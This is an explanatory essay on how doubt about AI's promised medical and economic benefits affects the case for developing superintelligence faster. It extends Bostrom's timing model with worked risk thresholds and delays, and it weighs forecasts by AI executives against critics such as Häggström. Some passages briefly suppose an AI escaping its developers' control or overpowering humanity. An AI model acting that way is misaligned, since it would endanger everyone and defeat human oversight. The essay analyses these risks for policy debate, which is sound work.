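# How doubt about AI's promised benefits affects the case for developing it faster

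## What is the argument that AI's benefits justify speed?

People who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence disagree about how fast it should advance. Some want to slow down because they fear that more powerful systems could do catastrophic harm and that safety research is running behind. Others argue that going slowly also does harm. They expect advanced AI to cure diseases and make the world much richer, and if they are right, each year of waiting leaves some people sick, poor or dead who need not have been. The benefits lost because an AI advance arrives later than it could have are called the cost of delay. This differs from losing the benefits forever, because a cure that arrives five years late can still help later patients, though not the people who died in those five years.

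Set out in steps, the argument for speed goes like this:

1. Advanced AI will bring very large benefits, above all longer and healthier lives and far greater wealth.
2. Those benefits cannot arrive before the AI does, and until then people go on dying and living in poverty. Each day of delay therefore costs lives and wealth.
3. Anyone who would impose a cost that large on other people owes them a strong justification.
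4. So slowing AI down needs a strong justification.

Step 1 is a forecast. Step 2 also relies on an unstated forecast that delaying AI by a year would delay the cures and the wealth by about a year. Step 3 is a moral claim that hardly anyone in the debate would reject, and it leaves open whether safety could justify a delay.

The case for speed does not require AI to be safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for developing superintelligence fairly early, while accepting that it might kill everyone. By superintelligence he means, roughly, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He rejects opponents' frequent comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play walks away unharmed, whereas humanity without superintelligence goes on losing 170,000 people a day to disease, aging and other causes.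 He instead compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous bypass operation. Surgery might kill the patient today, but refusing it means living with a small daily risk that adds up. The patient can also ask whether a more skillful surgeon will be available next year, so the decision is about when to have the surgery as well as whether to have it.

### The promises

Step 1 relies heavily on forecasts by the people who run AI companies. The most detailed is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It describes what might follow if everything goes right after powerful AI arrives. Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes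 this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are usually new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks that if AI supplied more and better researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. One reason he gives is that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Another is that many came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes in general. A tenfold speedup sustained for 5 to 10 years would yield 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century".

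Amodei is very skeptical that anyone could fit a century of biology into a single year, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A laboratory waiting for its mice to grow gains little from extra intelligence, just as an air force short of planes gains little from extra pilots.

Amodei's predictions for the compressed century include prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95 percent or more in both cancer cases and cancer deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. For developing countries, he adds a "dream scenario" in which their economies grow by 20 percent a year. He says that these are guesses and that he used no rigorous method to produce the medical list. His timeline begins only once powerful AI exists. That condition is missing from headlines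 such as Mion (2026), *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, and, two months later, Ramesh (2026), *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, makes broader promises with less argument to support them. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expected enormous gains in quality of life from faster science, and abundant intelligence and energy during the 2030s. Most recently, on a podcast of December 6, 2026, he predicted that society would get "way richer" and the common cold would disappear, as reported by Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. He added that measured economic output might still fall, because AI pushes prices down while life improves. That may be true, but it makes the forecast hard to check against the usual statistics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,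 went further in November and expected major medical advances within 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026).

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, now expects artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, in two to three years. Earlier in 2026 he was saying three to five. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, also reports that he compares it with the Industrial Revolution, predicting ten times the impact at ten times the speed, or a century of change in a decade. He thinks the public will feel the benefits first in health.

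All of these men have a commercial interest in being believed. Amodei himself says that AI companies that talk up the benefits "can come off like propagandists". His forecast is the easiest of those above to examine, because he gives his reasoning along with the number.

### Expected value

Most writers on the subject use expected value to weigh an uncertain benefit against an uncertain harm. They multiply the size of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

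Suppose a government can let developers release an AI system this year or make them wait until next year. If the system works as advertised, releasing it now saves 1 million lives that a year's wait would lose. But waiting would also allow more safety work, which would lower by one percentage point the chance of an accident that kills 50 million people. That would save 0.01 × 50 million, or 500,000, expected lives. If the system is certain to work, the government should not wait, because waiting would lose more lives than it saves. But if the system has only a 40 percent chance of working and otherwise saves nobody, waiting would lose 0.4 × 1 million, or 400,000, expected lives, which is fewer than it saves, so the government should wait.

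The 0.4 in this example is a benefit discount, a factor between 0 and 1 that allows for the chance that a promised benefit fails or falls short. A system certain to save 400,000 people instead of the promised million would also have a discount of 0.4. Saving 400,000 people for certain has the same expected value as a 40 percent chance of saving a million. Some people would dispute that the two are equally good, but the example still shows that a decision can change even when the danger stays the same.

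### How a benefit can fall short

Doubts about the promised benefits come in three kinds, and different evidence bears on each.

Capability doubt is doubt that AI will become as powerful as its developers say. Amodei's forecast depends on AI that can do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments, directing the laboratory and inventing new methods. If the systems of the early 2030s were superb at analyzing data but mediocre at judging which experiment to run next, the compressed century would not happen, even though researchers would find the systems very useful.

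A bottleneck is a step outside AI itself, such as drug testing and regulatory review, that limits how fast capable AI produces benefits. In October 2026, Altman hoped that AI would identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within the next couple of years, EconoTimes reported in *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years*. The candidate would still need testing and review by the US Food and Drug Administration. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), puts the typical passage through the American or European regulatory pipeline at 7 to 8 years. At that pace, a candidate found in late 2028 would reach patients around 2036. Amodei expects drugs that work very well to go through much faster, and points to the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months.

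A bottleneck's effect on the case for speed depends on whether it adds a fixed delay or limits how much can get through. If every drug spends exactly eight years in testing, AI that arrives a year late still delays a cure by a year, so the testing time does not weaken the case for speed. But Amodei warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload" the regulators, and in that case producing drug candidates earlier may only lengthen the queue.

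In a distributional failure, the benefits exist but do not reach most people. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* puts output per person at about $75,000 a year in the United States and about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. A cancer therapy priced for American insurers could pass every trial and still be too expensive for most of the world's cancer patients. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI would spread to even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He is less confident about economic growth in those countries than about the science.

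### Whose lives count

How much harm a delay does also depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now, or will exist regardless of the choice, matter. On the impersonal view, possible future people matter too, so the loss from extinction includes all later generations.

Suppose that waiting ten years would make AI safer. Suppose also, generously, that without the wait AI would have saved everyone who dies in those years. At today's rate, that is somewhat over 600 million people, or about one in thirteen of everyone alive. If we count lives on the person-affecting view, the wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 7.5 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from ten years of safety research, unless the risk was high to begin with.

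The calculation comes out very differently on the impersonal view. If humanity could otherwise flourish for another million years (an arbitrary figure), a ten-year delay would use up only 0.001 percent of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 100,000. Bostrom made this type of argument in 2003, when he showed that even very long delays can be best on the impersonal view if they reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent ruin.

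His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal analysis for later. In a note at the top of the forum version, he says that judging the best timeline all things considered would require including other important factors. One defense of the paper in the comments was that the person-affecting view may be one component of a more plausible, more complicated ethics, and is worth studying on its own for that reason.

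The impersonal view can also favor speed if other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, grow while the world waits and advanced AI would help to contain them. Bostrom points out that, among existing people, the old and the gravely ill have little time to wait and little to lose, so an early launch suits them better than it suits a healthy twenty-year-old. Still, doubt about the benefits weakens the person-affecting version of the argument most, because that version relies mainly on cures arriving within existing people's lifetimes.

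### Who argues for speed and who for caution

Bostrom, the most careful advocate of speed, finds that under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Altman put the case more bluntly in October 2026, when he said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the benefits (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*). He meant hacks, scams and misuse, not catastrophic risk or loss of control (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*).

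Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads recent papers by Bostrom and Amodei as arguments for acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Part of his objection is person-affecting. He is 58 and would like to reach 65, and he thinks the race to superintelligence may prevent it.

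Few people who urge caution deny that AI's benefits could be large. As Bostrom reads them, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The executives who make the biggest promises also keep asking for restraint, and in 2026 they backed proposals for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. Altman told Fortune, in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. In the December podcast, he called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and then asked for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. Hassabis wants urgent action before artificial general intelligence arrives, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, though he also thinks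 bad regulation is worse than none.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI models, including mandatory outside testing and a government power to block their release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. But he wants faster regulatory review for drugs that AI helps discover, because there he worries more about delay than about danger.

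## How much does a smaller or less likely benefit lower the risk worth taking?

Bostrom's paper is useful for testing how doubt about the benefits affects the case for speed, because he gives each assumption a number that readers can change. In his simplest model, the only choice is whether to launch superintelligence today or never.

### Launching now or never

He assumes that the average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is the gap between a global life expectancy of roughly 73 and a median age of a little over 30. If the launch goes well, rejuvenation medicine follows, and everyone's yearly risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stays there. That risk is about 0.07 percent a year, and 1 divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years of life expectancy. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. Writing x for the probability that it goes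 badly, launching lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. That is the model's risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead still has the higher expected value.

The threshold is so high because the possible gain is 35 times as large as the possible loss. In the paper, Bostrom calls the figure of 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and other deaths unrelated to aging. When a reader objected that the figure looked arbitrary, he agreed that he had chosen it "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk, because he had seen opponents of AI claim the opposite.

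He also considers a much smaller benefit, in which medicine improves but people still age, so that they have 60 years left instead of 40. The threshold then drops to 33 percent. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, it rises to 67 percent.

He never varies the chance that the prize arrives. In all of his models, a launch that doesn't kill everyone brings the longer life for certain. It is easy to add the missing doubt, though the results below are an extension of his model and do not appear in his paper. Let q be the benefit discount, here the chance that a launch people survive really does bring the 1,400 years. If it doesn't, life continues as before, with 40 years left. A launch without catastrophe is then worth 40 + 1,360q years on average, and going ahead is better when

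(1 − x) × (40 + 1,360q) > 40

which rearranges to

x / (1 − x) < 1,360q / 40

The left side is the odds of catastrophe, so the tolerable odds equal the expected years gained divided by the 40 years at stake. At full benefit, they are 34 to 1, which is the 97 percent risk above. If the benefit has a one-in-ten chance, they fall to 3.4 to 1, or a 77 percent risk.

| Chance that the benefit arrives (q) | Risk threshold if it means 1,400 years of life | Risk threshold if it means 60 years of life |
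|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 3% | 0.05% |

If the chance that the promises come true, q, drops from 100 to 50 percent, the threshold in the middle column falls by less than three percentage points. It falls to 50 percent only when q is about 3 percent, where the expected gain equals the 40 years at stake. Well below that, cutting q tenfold cuts the tolerable risk nearly tenfold.

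The right-hand column starts much lower. Going from 1,360 extra years to 20 divides the benefit by 68, so a certain gain of 20 years has the same expected value as a 1.5 percent chance of 1,360. Only an extreme skeptic would put AI's chance of succeeding in medicine that low, but many people who expect it to succeed have in mind about 20 extra years, from better cancer drugs and fewer heart attacks. Doubt about the size of the benefit can therefore weaken the argument more than doubt about its likelihood. Someone who believes nearly everything in the forecasts except the end of aging can still end up with a threshold of a third.

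Dario Amodei's guess of a 150-year lifespan falls in between. If it applied to people already alive, someone in their early thirties would gain about 77 years. The threshold would be 66 percent if that gain were certain and 16 percent if it had a one-in-ten chance of happening.

Two assumptions behind the table favor going ahead. The first is that a disappointing launch leaves people no worse off than before. It might instead leave them with 30 years rather than 40, perhaps because weaker AI had made weapons easier to build. If so, the threshold for the 1,400-year prize would barely move at a q of 0.1, but at a q of 0.01 it would fall from 25 percent to about 8 percent. The second assumption is that x stays the same however large or likely the benefit is, which ignores any link between how powerful the AI is and how dangerous it is.

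### Choosing a date

Nobody has to choose between today and never. In Bostrom's timing model people pick a launch date, and safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by a constant fraction each year until then. At 10 percent a year, an initial risk of 20 percent becomes 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. Meanwhile people keep dying at the ordinary rate of 1 in 40 a year. The delay that gives the longest average life is

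t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and ln is the natural logarithm. The rate of safety progress, r, is about 0.105 when risk falls by 10 percent a year. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

The formula compares the expected years of life that people gain and lose by waiting a little longer. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, waiting at first gains them about 29.5 years for each year of delay, because the launch becomes less likely to kill them. They also lose about 27 years, even after counting the time people live while they wait, because some die before the launch and miss the 1,400 years. So waiting is slightly better than launching immediately, but after eight months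 the gain no longer exceeds the loss.

By then the risk has fallen only to 18.6 percent. At this rate of safety progress, launching becomes best once the risk falls to that level, wherever it began. If it starts at 50 percent, people should wait 9.4 years for it to fall that far. So even with the option of waiting, launching is best in the model when there is still a nearly one in five chance that it kills everyone.

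Bostrom runs the formula for starting risks from 1 to 99 percent and for safety progress from nothing to 99 percent a year. Most of the delays are short. When progress is very fast, a couple of years removes most of the danger. When it is very slow, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime. The long delays, of ten years or more, occur when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. (A reader who recomputed the table found one misprint. At 95 percent risk and 1 percent progress a year, the delay should be about 31 years, not 14.3.)

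With the benefit discount in the same formula, a launch that people survive is worth 40 + 1,360q years, so m₁ becomes 1/(40 + 1,360q). If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay grows from 8 months at full benefit to 11 months at q = 0.5, 2.8 years at q = 0.1, and 13 years at q = 0.01. For a certain gain of 20 years, the best delay is 11 years. These results also extend his model.

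A discount lengthens the wait because it reduces what people lose by waiting faster than it reduces what they gain. When q is 0.01, people who survive the launch can expect 53.6 years. Each year of delay still gains them about 1.1 expected years, since dying in a catastrophe would take nearly everything they have. But the loss from waiting has dropped from 27 years to less than a tenth of a year, because people who die before the launch miss only a small improvement on the life they already had. People therefore wait to launch until the risk falls to about 5 percent.

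At full benefit, the best delay is only slightly better than launching immediately or waiting five years. Launching immediately gives an average of 1,120 years, waiting eight months gives 1,121, and waiting five years gives about 1,094, or 2 percent less. But when the benefit is doubtful, launching immediately gives up most of the available improvement over never launching. At q of 0.01, never launching gives 40 years, launching immediately gives 42.9, and waiting 13 years gives 47.9.

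These results depend on safety research reducing the risk quickly enough. If risk falls by only 1 percent a year from 20 percent, launching at once remains the best choice at q of 0.1, and also for the certain 20-year gain. Waiting is better only at q of 0.01, where the best delay is about ten years. Someone who doubts the benefits but also thinks that a pause would produce no useful safety work has little reason to delay. That person is choosing, roughly, between launching now and never launching, so the thresholds in the table apply.

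Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the actual system, and slower progress after they have solved the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away and risk falls by 10 percent a year until it arrives. Risk then falls at 70 percent a year for three and a half months, 25 percent for the next year, 10 percent for the following five years, and 2 percent after that. If the risk today is 20 percent, the best plan is to pause for 3.6 months once the system exists before launching it. If developers could also speed up development, the best plan would be to have the system right away and pause for 1.3 years, so they would launch it sooner despite the longer pause.

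This is the basis for his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AI quickly and then pausing before launch. The rates are illustrative. The case for speed depends on people losing a lot with each year they wait for the benefit. Discounting the benefit reduces that loss, so it weakens the case for speed more than the case for the pause. In another version of the model, he adds safety tests, and people decide whether to launch as the results come in.

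### Impatience and the value of extra years

So far a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as a year of life now. Many economists would give it less weight. Bostrom tries this with a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, meaning that people simply care less about later years. (He handles the chance of dying before then separately.)

Discounting future years changes the numbers more than anything else in his paper. At 3 percent a year, 40 years of remaining life are worth about 18 years of life today, and 1,400 years are worth about 33. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, rather than 35 times as much, and the highest risk worth taking in the now-or-never model falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. Even a life expectancy of a billion years would be worth only about 33 years today, because years after the first century or two count for almost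 nothing.

Impatience also changes which kind of doubt matters more. The table below uses the same extension as before and shows delays for a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Benefit | Threshold and best delay, all years equal | Threshold and best delay, 3% time preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, certain | 97%, 8 months | 44%, 2.6 years |
| 1,400 years, one chance in ten | 77%, 2.8 years | 7%, 20 years |
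| 60 years, certain | 33%, 11 years | 15%, 13 years |

If all years count equally, someone who expects a modest but certain benefit from AI should be more cautious than someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of ending aging. With a 3 percent time preference, the second person should be more cautious. The first 20 extra years come relatively soon and keep much of their value, while the other 1,340 come late and lose nearly all of theirs. This leaves the value of ending aging too small to make up for the 90 percent chance that it won't happen.

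The tolerable risk therefore depends heavily on how much people care about their distant future, which has nothing to do with AI. The 97 percent threshold applies only if people care as much about their lives a thousand years from now as about next year. Philosophers often defend that attitude, but most people don't seem to plan that way.

A higher quality of life after launch, by contrast, raises the risk worth taking. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the threshold at a 3 percent time preference rises from 44 percent to 72 percent. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, a starting risk of 20 percent then calls for no wait, and the wait for a starting risk of 50 percent drops from 11.3 years to 6.7. Impatience can even become a reason to hurry, since impatient people want the better life to begin soon. But however good life after launch would be, waiting is still best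 if the risk is high enough and falling fast enough, because a person has to survive the launch to enjoy that life.

The last refinement accounts for people valuing additional years less when they already have many. Bostrom observes that few people would risk their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left, and that some would refuse even if they were also offered $10,000. Someone who cared only about the expected number of years would be indifferent to the toss without the money and would accept it with the money. Bostrom represents people's reluctance with a standard economic formula in which the value of a life grows more slowly than its length. When he uses health studies to set how much more slowly, doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so people would accept a 40 percent risk of death to double it, but not the coin toss's 50 percent risk.

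He adds this to the version with a 3 percent time preference and doubled quality of life. For a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait lengthens again, from 6.7 years to 8.4, with a 20.6 percent risk at launch. The results are much less stable when safety progress is slow. When risk falls by only 1 percent a year from 50 percent, the recommendation is to launch at once if people care only about years, wait 29 years if they are also impatient, launch at once if life also becomes twice as good, and wait 4.4 years if extra years also lose value. The paper describes this kind of change as moving the results without overturning them, which is fair for most cells in his tables but not for these.

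Diminishing value also lowers the risk worth taking for a long shot. A certain 20-year gain and a 1 in 68 chance of gaining 1,360 years offer the same expected years, so both had a threshold of 33 percent in the earlier calculation. If his curvature is included but impatience and quality are left out, the threshold falls to about 26 percent for the certain gain and about 16 percent for the long shot. A huge but unlikely benefit is worth less to cautious people than the plain average suggests, so the middle column of the first table sets its threshold too high. At q of 0.1, the threshold would be 56 percent instead of 77.

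Some people would go further and say that a life is complete at about seventy and that later years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and concedes that it would make the best launch date significantly later. He rejects it because he thinks people who hold it confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence about whether they would value life after age 800.

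### What the models leave out

Bostrom warned readers not to fixate on the numbers. He said the simplest model shows only that, given its assumptions, life expectancy rises at any risk below 97 percent, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also said the paper implies no particular policy, partly because nobody controls the timing. A badly designed pause might push development into secret military programs or become a permanent ban. Chip and algorithm research might also continue during the pause, causing AI to advance suddenly when it ended.

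He was less cautious in the PDF's introduction, where he called it "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The forum version has "plausible", which is the better word once the benefit discount is added.

One of the omissions is that some of the extra years might come from medicine that doesn't need superintelligence, which would make the benefit smaller in a way that q does not capture. If effective anti-aging treatments were on their way, people would have less to lose by waiting for a safer launch, and Bostrom gives an example in which the right delay might be 50 years. A commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such treatments are, although he admits how much they would matter. Bostrom replied, without giving a probability, that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might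 speed it up.

The largest omission is future generations. One reader reran the timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for those who come after. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, and these people would still expect to live 1,008 years. Immediate launch was no longer best in any case in the original table, and the shortest delay was about four years. The sacrifice is small because, as the flat averages above showed, waiting a few more years reduces life expectancy relatively little in the model. The short delays therefore depend on people not caring about future generations at all, rather than just caring about themselves more.

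Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) counts the survival of humanity as a whole. It weighs the one-time danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers that build up while the world waits. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, and added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. A few percent is far below Bostrom's thresholds at full benefit. In the first table, they fall that low only with one chance in a thousand of the full prize, or one in ten of the 20-year gain.

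### Preferences and consent

Häggström agrees that the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if someone builds a superintelligence that shares human aims. But he objects to treating average length and quality of life as if they were all that people want. He argues that ordinary people wouldn't accept a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would think anyone who asked what risk was worth taking was out of their mind.

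This is a guess about public opinion, and he offers no survey to support it. Suppose someone has 40 years left to live and cares only about expected years. Under the odds rule, they would refuse a 1 percent risk of death only if they thought the offer was worth less than five months of life. Since the offer is 1,360 extra years, they would have to think it had less than about a 1 in 3,400 chance of being real. Some people may well believe that, but it seems likelier that most would refuse for reasons the model leaves out, such as their children's futures, a dislike of gambling with everyone's life at once, or no wish to live for a thousand years.

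Häggström's most striking example is less representative than he makes it sound. He points out that the paper contains cases where launching immediately is best even at a 95 percent risk of doom. This is true when all years count equally and safety research achieves nothing. If later years are discounted at 3 percent a year, the best choice in the same case is never to launch.

Commenters on the forum also brought up people's preferences. Bostrom agreed that people want good lives for their children, which favors a later launch, but said they also want good lives for their parents, which favors an earlier one. He said the desire for humanity to survive belonged to the analysis he had "lamely" set aside. Another commenter pointed out that his arithmetic treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can have long lives. Bostrom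 answered that there may be good reasons to judge these differently, including the gross inequality of the second outcome. That answer is sensible, but it relies on valuing equality, which the calculation of expected years doesn't include.

The objection about consent would stand even if the model got everyone's preferences right. Häggström thinks that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he concedes may be too much. He would settle for a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shockingly elitist that the paper never mentions consent. In the surgery analogy, a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the odds are good, and this operation would be performed on all eight billion people at once.

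Not everyone would want the launch, either. For a guaranteed gain of 20 years, the average person, with 40 years left, should accept a risk of up to 33 percent. By the same rule, someone with 8 years left should accept up to 71 percent, and someone with 60 years left only 25. At a risk of 40 percent, the launch would be a good bet for the person with 8 years left and a bad one for the person with 60. Averaging over the two doesn't settle whether one may impose the launch on the other. Doubt about the benefit makes the disagreement worse, because if 1,400 years were guaranteed, both would accept almost any risk.

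A commenter similarly complained that the paper hands the patient's decision to a social planner. Bostrom replied that analyzing a choice's consequences doesn't require deciding who ought to make it, just as a patient can use an analysis of the surgery and still make the decision. He expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks the useful question is which way different people would want to nudge it. This reply answers the charge that he wants a planner in control, but it leaves open what anyone owes to the people who would say no.

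Häggström also suspects that the restriction to existing people is a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions while they circulate among people who want to hear them. He names Amodei as a reader he worries about. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as loose support for acceleration, Bostrom called that plausible. He said he had no particular talent for staying on message and feared that trying much harder would remove whatever value his work had.

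## If AI is overhyped, are the risks overhyped too?

In the last section, the danger stayed fixed, so the thresholds fell as the benefit became less likely. That assumption is more reasonable for some doubts than for others. Expecting drug trials to delay cures is no reason to think AI is safer. But someone who thinks AI will never be clever enough to end aging should probably also think it less likely to be clever enough to kill everyone. If both outcomes depend on the same capability, doubt about that capability should lower our estimates of both the benefit and the danger.

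### Why capability doubt can cancel out

Let c be the chance that AI becomes powerful enough both to cure and to destroy, and suppose that weaker AI changes nothing much. Let x now stand for the probability of catastrophe if AI does become that powerful, and q for the chance that the cures then arrive as promised. In Bostrom's now-or-never model, where people have 40 years to lose and 1,360 to gain, going ahead changes the average life by

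c × [(1 − x) × 1,360q − x × 40] years

The bracket contains the expected gain minus the expected loss. Because c multiplies both, it can bring the result closer to zero but cannot change its sign. If x is 20 percent and the cures are certain to follow, the bracket comes to 1,080 years. A skeptic who gives AI one chance in ten of becoming that powerful would expect to gain 108 years and should still go ahead. If the gain were only 5 extra years, the bracket would come to minus 4 years. The same skeptic would expect to lose about five months instead of four years, and should still refuse.

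The best launch date also stays the same. On these assumptions, the AI would have been dangerous in the same cases in which it would have cured people, so waiting can help or harm them only in those cases. The table extends Bostrom's model again, with a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| What is in doubt | Risk threshold, if AI becomes powerful | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
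| Nothing | 97% | 8 months |
| One chance in ten that AI becomes powerful | 97% | 8 months |
| One chance in ten that powerful AI delivers the cures | 77% | 2.8 years |

So "AI is overhyped" is a weaker reply than it sounds, both to accelerationists and to campaigners for a pause. It is a good reason to care less about the whole question and work on something else, but it doesn't help decide which side is right.

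Doubts about bottlenecks and distributional failure are different because they apply inside the bracket. A slow regulator can keep a cure from patients, but it doesn't stop an AI system that has escaped its developers' control. If the cures reach one person in ten, the average gain falls by nine-tenths while everyone still bears the danger. These doubts lower q without changing x, so they do reduce the risk worth taking.

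### When it does not cancel

The cancellation holds only if AI needs the same level of ability to deliver cures as to cause a catastrophe, and it may not. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI stalls at a level where it can help someone build a terrible weapon but can't do much for medicine, and a 5 percent risk of catastrophe if it does. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.05 × 40, or 0.6 years. This hardly matters against a gain of 1,400 years. But if powerful AI would bring only 20 extra years, with the same 20 percent risk, the bracket comes to 8 years. A person who puts c at 20 percent then expects to gain 1.6 years and lose 0.6, while a person who puts it at 5 percent expects to gain 0.4 and lose 0.6. The second person should oppose going ahead *because* they doubt that AI will become powerful.

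AI might instead need to be more capable to cause a catastrophe than to provide benefits. Overpowering humanity is presumably harder than finding a better cancer drug, so AI might stall at a level that is useful and fairly safe. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is achievable could then dismiss most of the danger and still expect some of the benefit. They would worry less about AI in general, but they would have little reason to hurry toward stronger systems if modest AI can supply the drugs without the added danger.

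Some downsides of developing AI don't depend on whether it succeeds. Companies build data centers before they know how good the next models will be, and an employer who lays off staff in expectation of AI may not hire them back if the software disappoints. If these downsides were as bad for the average person as losing half a year of life, and the bracket were again worth 8 years, going ahead would make sense only if c were above about 6 percent. Money already spent shouldn't count, since no decision now can recover it. Slowing down also has downsides that remain if AI disappoints, such as the cost of inspecting harmless systems.

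Finally, people who call AI overhyped often mean that it will come later than promised, and a later arrival could be safer. In Bostrom's timing model, if safety improves by 10 percent a year, a ten-year delay is long enough for a 50 percent risk to fall to the level at which launching is best. Slow progress would then have the same effect as a deliberate slowdown, without anyone having to agree to one. But this requires researchers to keep making progress on safety before they have the system itself to study. By the same reasoning, faster progress than expected looks worse because it leaves less time for safety work. The forecasting record therefore matters here, even if a single number for c would cancel.

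### How the forecasts have done

Progress over the past two years is evidence against the view that AI is overhyped, at least where hype means exaggerating what the systems can do. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most of what they expected in six months took six to 18.

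| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
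| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did and still underestimated it. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often split the difference between the old trend and the new one. And when a benchmark score doubled, say from 2 to 4 percent, he added another couple of points, though on a steady trend he should have expected it to double again.

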